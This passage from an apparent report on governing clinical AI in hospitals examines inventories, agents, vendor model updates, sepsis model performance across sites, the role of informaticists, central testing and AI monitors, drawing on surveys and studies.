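Average results can also hide important cases. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. If Njeri had sent the baby home, the mistake might not have become apparent within the trial's 14 days.

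### Committees and inventories

A hospital can supervise a system only if it knows the system exists. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* (Davis, 2026) reports that 84% of US health systems have a committee on AI and 59% have a formal process for evaluating new tools, but only 10% have an automated inventory of the AI tools they are running.

All three figures come from one survey of 51 organizations by the foundation of CHIME, an association of health care IT executives. Censinet (2025), which sells risk management products, announced the results. The percentages correspond to about 43 organizations with committees and five with automated inventories. Even if the 51 were a random sample, the true share with automated inventories could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. Some of the others may keep a less reliable list by hand. Chance doesn't explain the gap between having a committee and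 having an automated inventory, but 51 organizations are too few to describe "U.S. health systems" in general.

Other surveys suggest that many hospitals don't know which AI tools they are running. Advisory Board (2025) reports that 29% of respondents in one survey had adopted and enforced policies on listing their models, tracing where they came from and approving them, while 48% were still drafting their policies. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 151 leaders, 70% of whom had discovered a tool built with AI that was handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports that nearly three quarters of organizations at least sometimes deploy AI without that approval, though the figure comes from Imprivata, a security company that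 benefits if the problem looks serious.

Figures on how many hospitals evaluate AI locally vary with who answers and what counts as a test. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that about two thirds of US hospitals that use predictive models check them for accuracy and half check for bias. In a 2026 survey of more than two dozen health system leaders, 92% said they tested outside vendors' tools before using them, but only 44% had a dedicated testing environment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UPMC, KLAS Research study examines AI adoption trends, governance barriers*. "Testing" could mean anything from running a model silently on a year of local patients to having a few doctors try it for an afternoon.

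*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) says that supervision needs more than a committee. Each tool should have one owner who knows the clinical work it affects and another who understands the technology, even if a vendor built the tool. A separate team should oversee them. The inventory should list each tool's purpose, its intended users and the person accountable for it. Some health systems already send every patient safety report that might involve AI to a specialist for review.

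That last step matters because the usual ways of finding harm work less well for AI. Patients and families often notice medical errors early, but they may not know that software influenced a decision. A nurse who reports a wrong dose may not know either. Unless somebody checks whether AI was involved, the hospital could investigate ten such reports one at a time without connecting them to the same tool.

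### Agents and models that vendors update

An agent can carry out several steps of a task without a person approving each one, which makes its work harder to check. *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026) describes the software company Oracle's work on agents that handle referrals, the requests for a specialist to see a patient. Such an agent might read the referral letter, suggest a clinic, place the patient in a queue and update the record. Oracle's approach keeps people involved in consequential actions. Josephson distinguishes software that helps someone interpret information from software with permission to change something.

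If an agent were right 98% of the time at each of those four steps, and the errors were independent, it would get the whole referral right about 92% of the time. A reviewer who sees only the final queue may approve a patient's place in it without realizing that the agent misread the letter. Josephson suggests checking whether reviewers can see the source and correct a suggestion before it enters the workflow, and whether the software shows its uncertainty.

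Staff time also limits review. If an agent handles 500 referrals a day and a proper review takes two minutes, checking them all takes almost 17 hours of staff time. A hospital will probably review only some, so it has to decide which. Someone with clinical knowledge would look closely at referrals the agent marked as routine, because a patient with a possible cancer could wait for months without anybody noticing. An urgent appointment given to a healthy patient is wasteful, but the specialist will discover the mistake within days.

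Supervising an agent therefore means logging what it reads and changes, and comparing samples of its work over time to catch the kind of drift described earlier.

AI has also made it easier for staff to create tools without going through a builder program. An Oracle product leader quoted by Josephson said AI could help someone build an application in a day. A nurse who knows what her ward needs could now build the tool herself, but she may not know how to test it or which data she is allowed to use. Surescripts, a health information network, gives its employees specific rules about which models they can use, for what purposes and in which environments.

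Language models also change while hospitals are using them. The trial in Kenya used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and Penda designed AI Consult to make switching models easy. Because the alert threshold depends on how the model applies a set of examples, a switch could change the number of interruptions even if nobody edited the instructions. After a switch, Penda would need to recheck at least the alert rate and the quality of the advice, for instance by rerunning test cases as Stanford does.

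*The CEO's Guide to AI Governance in Healthcare*, from the health technology association HIMSS, recommends asking vendors how they announce updates and whether the hospital can return to an earlier version. A hospital should ask these questions during contract negotiations. If it waits until after a bad update, the vendor may have already retired the version it wants back.

### Who can say no

CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, dropped an ambient scribe vendor while renegotiating its contract because the vendor could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). A 25-member committee that includes people from clinical care, technology, ethics and finance made the decision. The case shows that a hospital system can turn down a vendor whose product it wants. But the objection was to the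 contract terms, so we can't tell from this case whether anyone at CommonSpirit would have noticed if the scribe's notes had become less accurate.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had the opposite problem. It let staff use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information, and clinicians used them to draft notes and summarize patients' care. The department's inspector general examined this use in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). VA leaders had compared the tools to search engines and emphasized that each user was responsible for checking the output.

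VA had almost no oversight beyond those individual checks. It could not measure how much clinicians used the tools for patient care or identify which notes contained AI-generated text. Staff had shared at least 79 clinical prompts through an internal application, but VA did not centrally evaluate the prompts or their results. VA OIG had already warned in January 2026 that VA had no formal process for reporting and tracking safety problems with generative AI. If the same prompt had produced the same dangerous omission at 20 hospitals, VA would have had no ready way to connect the cases.

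Authority was also unclear. Two offices coordinated AI for health care without a formal relationship between them, and other VA offices and field staff could develop or acquire AI without formal approval. VA had classified its ambient scribe as "high-impact", a federal category that requires testing before launch and human oversight. It had not classified the chat tools this way, although clinicians used them for similar work, so the safeguards for an AI-written note depended on which product the clinician used.

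Neither tool could search the web during the inspectors' review, but VA later reported that Copilot Chat could. Clinicians might now get newer, and possibly less reliable, information from a tool with the same name.

VA OIG made three recommendations on using and overseeing the chat tools, evaluating them as high-impact, and including AI risks in existing patient safety programs. The head of VA's health system accepted the last two and agreed in principle with the first. VA has also begun work to let staff report AI-related events through its patient safety system. That would help with supervision, provided clinicians recognize when AI has contributed to an error.

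In England, a named clinician has a formal role in deciding whether to use a system. The DCB0160 standard requires organizations that deploy health software to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer must approve the safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Another standard, DCB0129, sets similar requirements for manufacturers.

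The arrangement has an advantage over a large committee because it makes one person with clinical knowledge responsible for the judgment, and that person can't assume somebody else has checked. But the officer does not review individual outputs, and a safety case written before launch could soon be out of date if the vendor keeps updating the model. The officer's approval protects patients only if the organization takes a refusal seriously and gives the officer enough information to reconsider later.

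American rules divide the work differently. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance with seven elements, including formal governance, continuing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events and staff training. In 2026, the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI. HIMSS explains that it assesses how an organization governs AI and does not certify individual products. A certified hospital could still use a sepsis model that works badly on its own patients, though it should be more likely to discover the problem.

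Federal rules have dealt mainly with information and products. According to Davis, the HTI-1 rule required vendors of certified record systems to disclose 31 facts about the AI in their decision support, including the data behind the model and its known limitations. These disclosures would have helped the informaticists who suspected that Epic's first sepsis model had a poor target. But the rule doesn't give hospitals the staff to read the disclosures or informaticists the power to act on them.

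The Food and Drug Administration regulates AI that counts as a medical device, including some decision support. Joyce and colleagues point out that many documentation and administrative tools fall outside its authority, and some fall outside federal regulation altogether. The hospital may be the only organization able to test, monitor and withdraw such a tool.

Joyce and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to pause, change or retire each tool in an emergency, and who makes the final decision. How hard a tool is to stop depends on what it does. If Penda switched off AI Consult, its clinical officers could continue seeing patients as they did before. A hospital that switched off an agent handling 500 referrals a day would need enough staff to process them by hand and to go back through the referrals the agent had already put in the wrong queue.

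## Do mixed clinical and technical roles improve AI? The argument and its objections

Before anyone can use the authority to change a tool, somebody has to notice that it needs changing and know what to change. The case for giving that job to people with both clinical and technical skills depends on five claims:

1. What a system should do depends on local conditions.
2. Neither clinicians nor developers can specify and correct it on their own.
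3. One person with both skills does this better than separate specialists or better software.
4. That person has the time, independence and power to act.
5. What worked for rules and risk scores also works for language models and agents.

The argument depends on all five claims being true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the whole argument would have only about a 33% chance. In practice the claims overlap, and some may be true of certain hospitals or systems but not others.

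### How much depends on the hospital

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies, published between January 2018 and August 2025, that report external tests of the prediction models Epic supplies with its record system. The table gives AUROCs for the five models with more than one study.

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Average of outside tests | Range of outside tests |
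|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death, for end-of-life planning | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Some of the low results come from unusual groups of patients. The 0.51 for readmission, for instance, was for people receiving antibiotics by drip or injection outside the hospital. The sepsis results all cover ordinary admissions, but two of the eleven came from the University of Michigan and the other nine from a single network of hospitals, so their average is weak evidence about American hospitals in general.

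The differences within the network are more informative, because the same researchers tested the same model at all nine hospitals. At the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56. At the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%, it was 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. This may be because early sepsis is harder to recognize in someone who is already very ill. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, which are often not the hospitals that develop and study them.

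In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that most of the studies covered first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. This is largely fair. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the gap between the best and worst AUROC was 0.19 for the old model and 0.10 for the new one. Epic's reported AUROC for the new model, 0.83 to 0.86, was also more realistic than its figures for the old one and fell within the range that outside tests found. But more than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

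Epic's success with the second version weakens the case for informaticists in one respect. If hospitals differ mainly in who their patients are, retraining the software on local records can adjust for much of the difference, and this takes little clinical judgment. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* offers supporting evidence from within one hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care, though some of that gap may only reflect how many patients each department had. Machine-learning models held up better across departments than fixed scoring rules did.

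But retraining can't settle what a hospital wants from a model. At the same cutoff, Epic's end-of-life score flagged 63% of deaths among Stanford patients with metastatic cancer but 23% among older adults in the southeastern United States. Whether either figure is acceptable depends on what doctors do with the result. The first claim is therefore true, but fewer local decisions need a clinician than the variation in accuracy suggests.

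### The vendor's product and the hospital's version of it

Tests of drug alerts show how a vendor's product performs once hospitals are using it. The Leapfrog Group, which surveys American hospitals on safety, runs a test in which hospital staff enter made-up patients into their record system and order drugs that would harm them. The score is the share of dangerous orders that the system catches. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) gave this test to Medi-Span, a commercial database of drug rules, with every alert switched on, and it scored 94%. The 358 hospitals that used Medi-Span averaged 61% in 2017 and 69% in 2019, and in 2018 their scores ranged from 24% to 100%.

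A system with every alert switched on would interrupt doctors constantly, and the researchers did not measure how many needless alerts it would raise, so hospitals may not have made a good product worse. Two of the researchers work for Medi-Span's maker. Hospitals also did much better than the full product on one kind of error, giving a drug by the wrong route (95% against 50%). Some hospitals prevent such errors without any alert. For example, they offer the cancer drug vincristine only as an injection or infusion into a vein, so nobody can order it into the spinal fluid by mistake.

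The hospitals' worst results were for drugs that are risky at a patient's age, where they averaged 22% and the full product scored 100%. They have also struggled with drugs that harm a fetus. Medi-Span's developer had written rules for these and clinicians knew the danger, but the alerts failed when the record lacked the patient's current pregnancy status, which most hospitals find difficult to keep up to date. This is good support for the claim that neither developers nor clinicians can do the job alone.

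Researchers have also estimated how much of the variation in hospitals' scores depends on the vendor of their record system. Co and colleagues put it at 0.1%. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) put it at 9.9%, using results from 2,314 hospitals over ten years. The first figure is lower partly because more than three quarters of the Medi-Span hospitals used the same vendor, which left little difference between vendors to detect. In the larger study, hospitals with the best-scoring vendor scored 11 percentage points higher than those with minor vendors, after adjustment for size, location and similar characteristics. But hospitals with the same software still differ widely. In one health system, 2024 scores ranged from 26% to 89% across 16 hospitals that all used the same record system and drug database.

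Leadership, budgets, record-keeping and chance also contribute to whatever the vendor doesn't explain, so informaticists shouldn't get all the credit or blame for it. Neither study recorded whether a hospital employed informaticists, so neither can show who made the good decisions.

### Bridging as one person's job or several people's

The idea that hospitals need people who can work with both clinicians and IT staff goes back at least to *Implementing computerized physician order entry* (Ash, Stavri and colleagues, 2003), which stressed the importance of "special people". In the later study of seven organizations, an analyst told Ash and colleagues about IT staff who had called a request impossible when they had misunderstood what the clinicians were asking for.

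But at those seven organizations, one person rarely did all the bridging. Pharmacists connected the committees that oversee drugs with the people who built the alerts. Clinicians with technical training turned guidelines into rules. In small practices, the person who helped everyone else with the system was more often an office administrator than a clinician. At two sites, some of the analysts worked for the vendor. This is evidence for having people who bridge the clinical and technical groups, which is a weaker claim than that one person should have both sets of skills.

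Duke University Hospital divided the work in a similar way. Its Sepsis Watch system, which went live in November 2018, uses a deep learning model to estimate every hour whether each emergency patient will develop sepsis within four hours. Rapid response nurses, who normally help patients who suddenly get worse, monitor the results on a tablet from elsewhere in the hospital. When a patient is at high risk, a nurse reads the chart and phones the emergency physician. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that the patient gets the recommended tests and treatment. Duke chose these nurses because experience with an earlier alert had suggested that front-line staff were too tired of alerts to receive more, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*.

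Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. At first, some physicians worried that a call could lead to a malpractice suit if they decided not to treat. The nurses learned to begin calls by mentioning something from the chart, to show the physician they had looked at the patient's case. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, describe this as repair work because the nurses had to mend the usual relations with doctors, which the new system had disrupted. They argue that such work is often hidden and undervalued.

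The physicians were less enthusiastic than the nurses. One said every phone call was "completely disruptive to workflow". Another had noticed that he seemed to get a call about an hour after ordering blood cultures. If he was right, the model was partly using the physician's own suspicion to alert him, as Epic's first sepsis model probably did with antibiotic orders. A clinician can notice this kind of fault, and an engineer can confirm it. But both the nurses and the physicians said they didn't know enough to judge whether the model was valid, so a separate technical team had to do that. Boag, Hasan and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 people from the team of engineers and scientists behind the system.

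The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed Sepsis Watch, reports that the hospital has since doubled its compliance with the federal three-hour standard for treating sepsis. Compliance is a proxy for survival, and other changes at Duke could have contributed. If the system helped, it did so with nurses who could not change the model and engineers who did not treat patients. That counts against the third claim, at least for a hospital that can afford both groups.

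### A team of eleven in Colorado

The University of Colorado's health system uses sprints, in which a team spends two weeks in one clinic training the staff and fixing their part of the record system. Sieja, Whittington and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of a Sprint optimization and training intervention on time spent*, studied a sprint in a clinic with 26 doctors and other clinicians. The team of 11 dealt with 69 requests from staff. Afterwards, the average clinician spent 76 minutes a day in the record, down from 88.

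Most of the time saved was on orders, which fell from 22 minutes to 14. The most useful change was probably a list of common orders that clinicians had designed with help from a physician informaticist. This list is the study's most specific evidence for the mixed role, but the trainers also spent a lot of time teaching people to use it, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the list from the effect of the training. Clinicians who attended two training sessions saved about 20 minutes a day, while those who attended one saved no time overall. Those who attended twice may have been keener to change their habits.

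The clinic's total time in the record dropped by about six hours a day right after the sprint (with an interval from half an hour to almost twelve hours), but it began to rise after six months and was back to its old level within a year. If all 11 team members worked full time, the sprint took about 880 hours, and the clinic would need about seven months to recover them at six hours per working day. This estimate leaves out benefits such as better teamwork, and it ignores that a doctor's hour costs more than a trainer's. Sieja and colleagues suspect that software updates sent people back to older, slower ways of working, and they plan to repeat the sprints every two years.

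A single person can sometimes build a lot with the same tools. *Problem-oriented documentation* describes how staff at the same health system used methods from Epic's physician builder training, and some programming beyond it, to rebuild the screen where doctors write about each of a patient's problems. The project shows what such training makes possible, but not whether an analyst working closely with a doctor would have built something worse.

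No study in this group isolates the mixed role from the team, money and leadership around it.

| Study | What it compared | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Ash and colleagues | Nothing; all seven organizations had good reputations | People who bridge the two groups from whatever else made those organizations good |
| Sandhu and colleagues | Nurses' and physicians' opinions at one hospital | The nurses' work from the model, the tablet application and the engineers |
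| Sieja and colleagues | One clinic before and after | Informaticists from the other team members, and new tools from training |
| Co and colleagues; Classen and colleagues | Hospitals with the same or different vendors | Informatics staff from every other local difference |
| The randomized trial of beta-blocker alerts | Two designs of the same alert | Good design from the people who did it, since one team built both versions |

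The nurse informaticist who redesigned alerts in Atlanta comes closest, because she did most of the work herself, but even she had support from a physician and an engineer, and the hospital's permission. The third claim is therefore unproven. It is most plausible for small, frequent changes, where explaining the problem to a second person takes longer than fixing it.

### Time, independence and power

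Many hospitals have nobody in the role. The United States had 5,815 hospitals, according to the count Ash and colleagues used in 2012. If none of the physicians who held informatics certificates in 2025 had retired and they were spread evenly, there would be about one for every two hospitals. Adding certified informatics nurses raises that to about 1.1 per hospital. Many people do this work without a certificate, so these ratios understate the supply, but they suggest that a small hospital can't count on finding a specialist.

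A small hospital would also have trouble using an informaticist, because it has too few patients to train or check a model easily. Epic recommends training its second sepsis model on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters, which would take three and a half years to collect at a hospital with 10,000 a year. If the hospital then had 30 sepsis cases in a year and the model caught 18, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The informaticist could get around this shortage only by pooling data with other hospitals.

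Larger hospitals have more people but don't always give them time. Ash and colleagues found that clinicians who advised on decision support grew tired once the excitement of a new system wore off, and some organizations paid them to continue. At WakeMed, a health system in North Carolina, the chief medical information officer plans to have informaticists in every specialty. He told Becker's Hospital Review, for its article *Who will lead hospitals into the age of AI?*, that none of them specializes in AI.

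Some organizations give one executive a great deal of power. At TidalHealth in Maryland, one physician is both chief information officer and chief medical information officer, and leads the team that governs AI (Becker's Hospital Review, *How generative AI is rewriting the CIO role*). Sanford, a health system with many rural patients, has made a chief transformation officer accountable for how it evaluates, governs and expands new technology (American Hospital Association, *The C-Suite Rewrites the Org Chart*, 2026). This solves the problem of informaticists who notice a fault but can't act on it. But an executive whose success depends on expanding a tool has a reason to judge it favorably, and there may be nobody else in a position to object.

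The same problem affects anyone whose employer owns the system they oversee. Reporting that a sepsis model doesn't work may mean telling the people who bought it that they wasted the money. In the earlier cases, informaticists at UCSF stopped a harmful use of a no-show model, but Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the opioid menu. Training in medicine and software doesn't protect anyone from pressure from their employer, but secure employment and the right to report a problem outside the chain of command might.

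Informaticists also stand to gain from the conclusion that hospitals need more of them. Informatics researchers recommended creating more bridging roles, and the people who run the Colorado sprints evaluated their own program. In *Do health care organizations need a chief AI officer?*, Robeznieks (2024) describes a health technology conference panel whose members all said that hospitals did not need a separate AI executive. One of them was a chief medical information officer, whose own job might shrink if hospitals created the new post. He may well be right, and people who know a field are usually the ones who study it. Sieja and colleagues also published the unfavorable finding that their program's benefit had disappeared within a year. Still, the claim that hospitals need more informaticists deserves the same outside testing that informaticists rightly demand of vendors.

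### What carries over to language models

An informaticist can change less and less of a system as it moves from written rules to a vendor's language model.

| | Written rule | Vendor's risk score | Vendor's language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspect | Every criterion | Inputs, scores and results for local patients | The hospital's instructions, the records supplied and the output |
| Can change | Every criterion | Threshold, recipient and sometimes the training data | The hospital's instructions, the records supplied, and where the output appears |
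| Usually can't change | The record software underneath | The target and the type of model | The model's training, the developer's grading criteria and the timing of some updates |

Suppose doctors notice that an ambient scribe often leaves out a patient's reason for refusing a drug. An informaticist adds an instruction to record the reason for any refusal and tests it on 100 past consultations in which a patient refused treatment. Omissions fall from 20 to 5, but the scribe invents a reason in 3 of the new notes. She could find the faulty criterion in a written rule, but she can't look up why the language model invented a reason. She can reword the instruction and test again, or ask the vendor for help.

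Much of her work therefore moves from editing to testing. She still needs clinical knowledge to see that an invented refusal is worse than a missing one, because a later doctor might withhold a drug the patient would have accepted. She needs less programming and more statistics than someone who maintains alerts. Because the instructions are in plain language, a pharmacist who has never taken a builder course could also write the change herself, but she might not know how many consultations to test it on, or that she should look for new errors as well as the old one.

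Sepsis Watch shows that clinicians can work with a model that nobody can interpret. The nurses came to trust it because they saw which patients it flagged. However, Duke had built the model, so its engineers could retrain it if they agreed that it gave blood cultures too much weight. A hospital that buys a language model has to persuade the vendor to make that kind of change.

Co and colleagues expect AI-based drug advice to vary between hospitals even more than rule-based advice does, because differences in local data will add to differences in settings. They recommend testing it at least once a year. No trial has yet compared language models overseen by informaticists with those overseen in other ways. The fifth claim seems right about judging which errors matter but wrong about the ability to correct them directly.

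### Central testing

An outside body could test the systems at every hospital, including hospitals with no informaticist. The Leapfrog test is the best example. Most hospitals finish it in two or three hours, and it includes harmless orders so that a system can't score well by warning about every order. The number of hospitals taking it rose from 157 in 2009 to almost 3,000 in 2024, and the average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Hospitals that take it repeatedly tend to improve.

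Higher scores are also associated with less harm. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which hospitals had 4 fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5 additional points on the test. Co and colleagues report the same result as a 43% reduction, which implies a starting rate of about 9 injuries per 100 admissions. Much of this link must have another explanation than the score itself, such as careful hospitals both scoring higher and injuring fewer patients. If the score caused the whole difference, the national rise of almost 12 points would have prevented about 9 injuries per 100 admissions, nearly all of them, yet Classen and colleagues say that drug safety problems remain unacceptably common. Even so, no study of informaticists has linked their work to rates of patient harm across so many hospitals.

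The test's main strength is that it examines each hospital's system as the hospital has set it up. Federal certification of record systems mostly examined vendors' products before installation, and the part meant to test them in real use was never effective, according to Co and colleagues. They warn that proposed laboratories for certifying health AI could repeat the mistake. A central test would mainly replace an informaticist's judgment about what to check, because someone at the hospital would still have to fix the problems it finds.

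### Vendors and regulators

When a vendor improves a product, hundreds of hospitals can benefit at once, as with Epic's second sepsis model. No hospital's own informaticists could have achieved that. Making vendors legally responsible for results after installation would give them a stronger reason to improve their products, and would help small hospitals most.

However, researchers at hospitals showed that Epic's published figures for three of its older models were clearly too high. Vendors can't see everything that goes wrong after installation, such as an out-of-date pregnancy status, and they would have to rely on hospitals to adopt the improvements. A regulator could require outside tests before and after installation, but it would need hospitals to supply the data, and someone at each hospital would have to understand what the data meant.

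### AI monitors

Software can check other software's work on a larger scale than human reviewers can. A hospital without enough staff to review every referral its agent handles could have a second model read them all overnight. A rural hospital that can't hire an informaticist could also use such a monitor.

How much safety the monitor adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent misroutes 2% of referrals. If the monitor misses a tenth of those errors, 0.2% of all referrals are misrouted without being caught. If both models misread the same kinds of letter and the monitor misses half the errors, that rises to 1%, and the hospital may check fewer referrals by hand because it trusts the monitor.

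The evidence on AI monitors so far is mostly about accuracy, not effects on patients. In one test described earlier, an automated search for errors in medical answers caught most of the errors researchers had inserted but also flagged something in more than half of the original answers. Someone has to decide which flags matter and write the monitor's instructions, which are themselves a specification. AI monitors could reduce the number of informaticists a hospital needs, but for now they work best as a tool for whoever is already responsible.

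### Control by nurses and patients

Nurses are often the first to act on an alert, so they could oversee these systems directly, with the power to pause an alert that is doing harm. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada who was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis alert appeared. The charge nurse told him to put her in a room immediately. Decisions like this can't wait for a committee, and the nurse at the bedside has information the software lacks.

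Experience at Duke gives some support for giving nurses more control. Three of the eight nurses Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped develop Sepsis Watch, and the nurses worked out how to make the phone calls effective. But they could not assess the model, and a nurse on one ward sees too few cases to know whether an alert is wrong 70% or 90% of the time. Nurses who could pause an alert would need someone to tell them how often it is wrong. They would also need protected time, since an extra duty on a busy shift would probably go undone.

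Of all the groups involved, patients have the strongest claim to a say, but the evidence for any particular way of including them is the most limited. A patient can ask a doctor not to use an ambient scribe, but she can't refuse a sepsis score she doesn't know about. If she could, she might lose a useful warning. Patients helped design the more successful beta-blocker alert in Colorado, but the trial can't show how much they contributed. Patients on the committees that choose targets and thresholds might ask why a hospital prefers fewer alerts to finding more cases, though an informaticist would still have to explain what each choice would mean on the ward.
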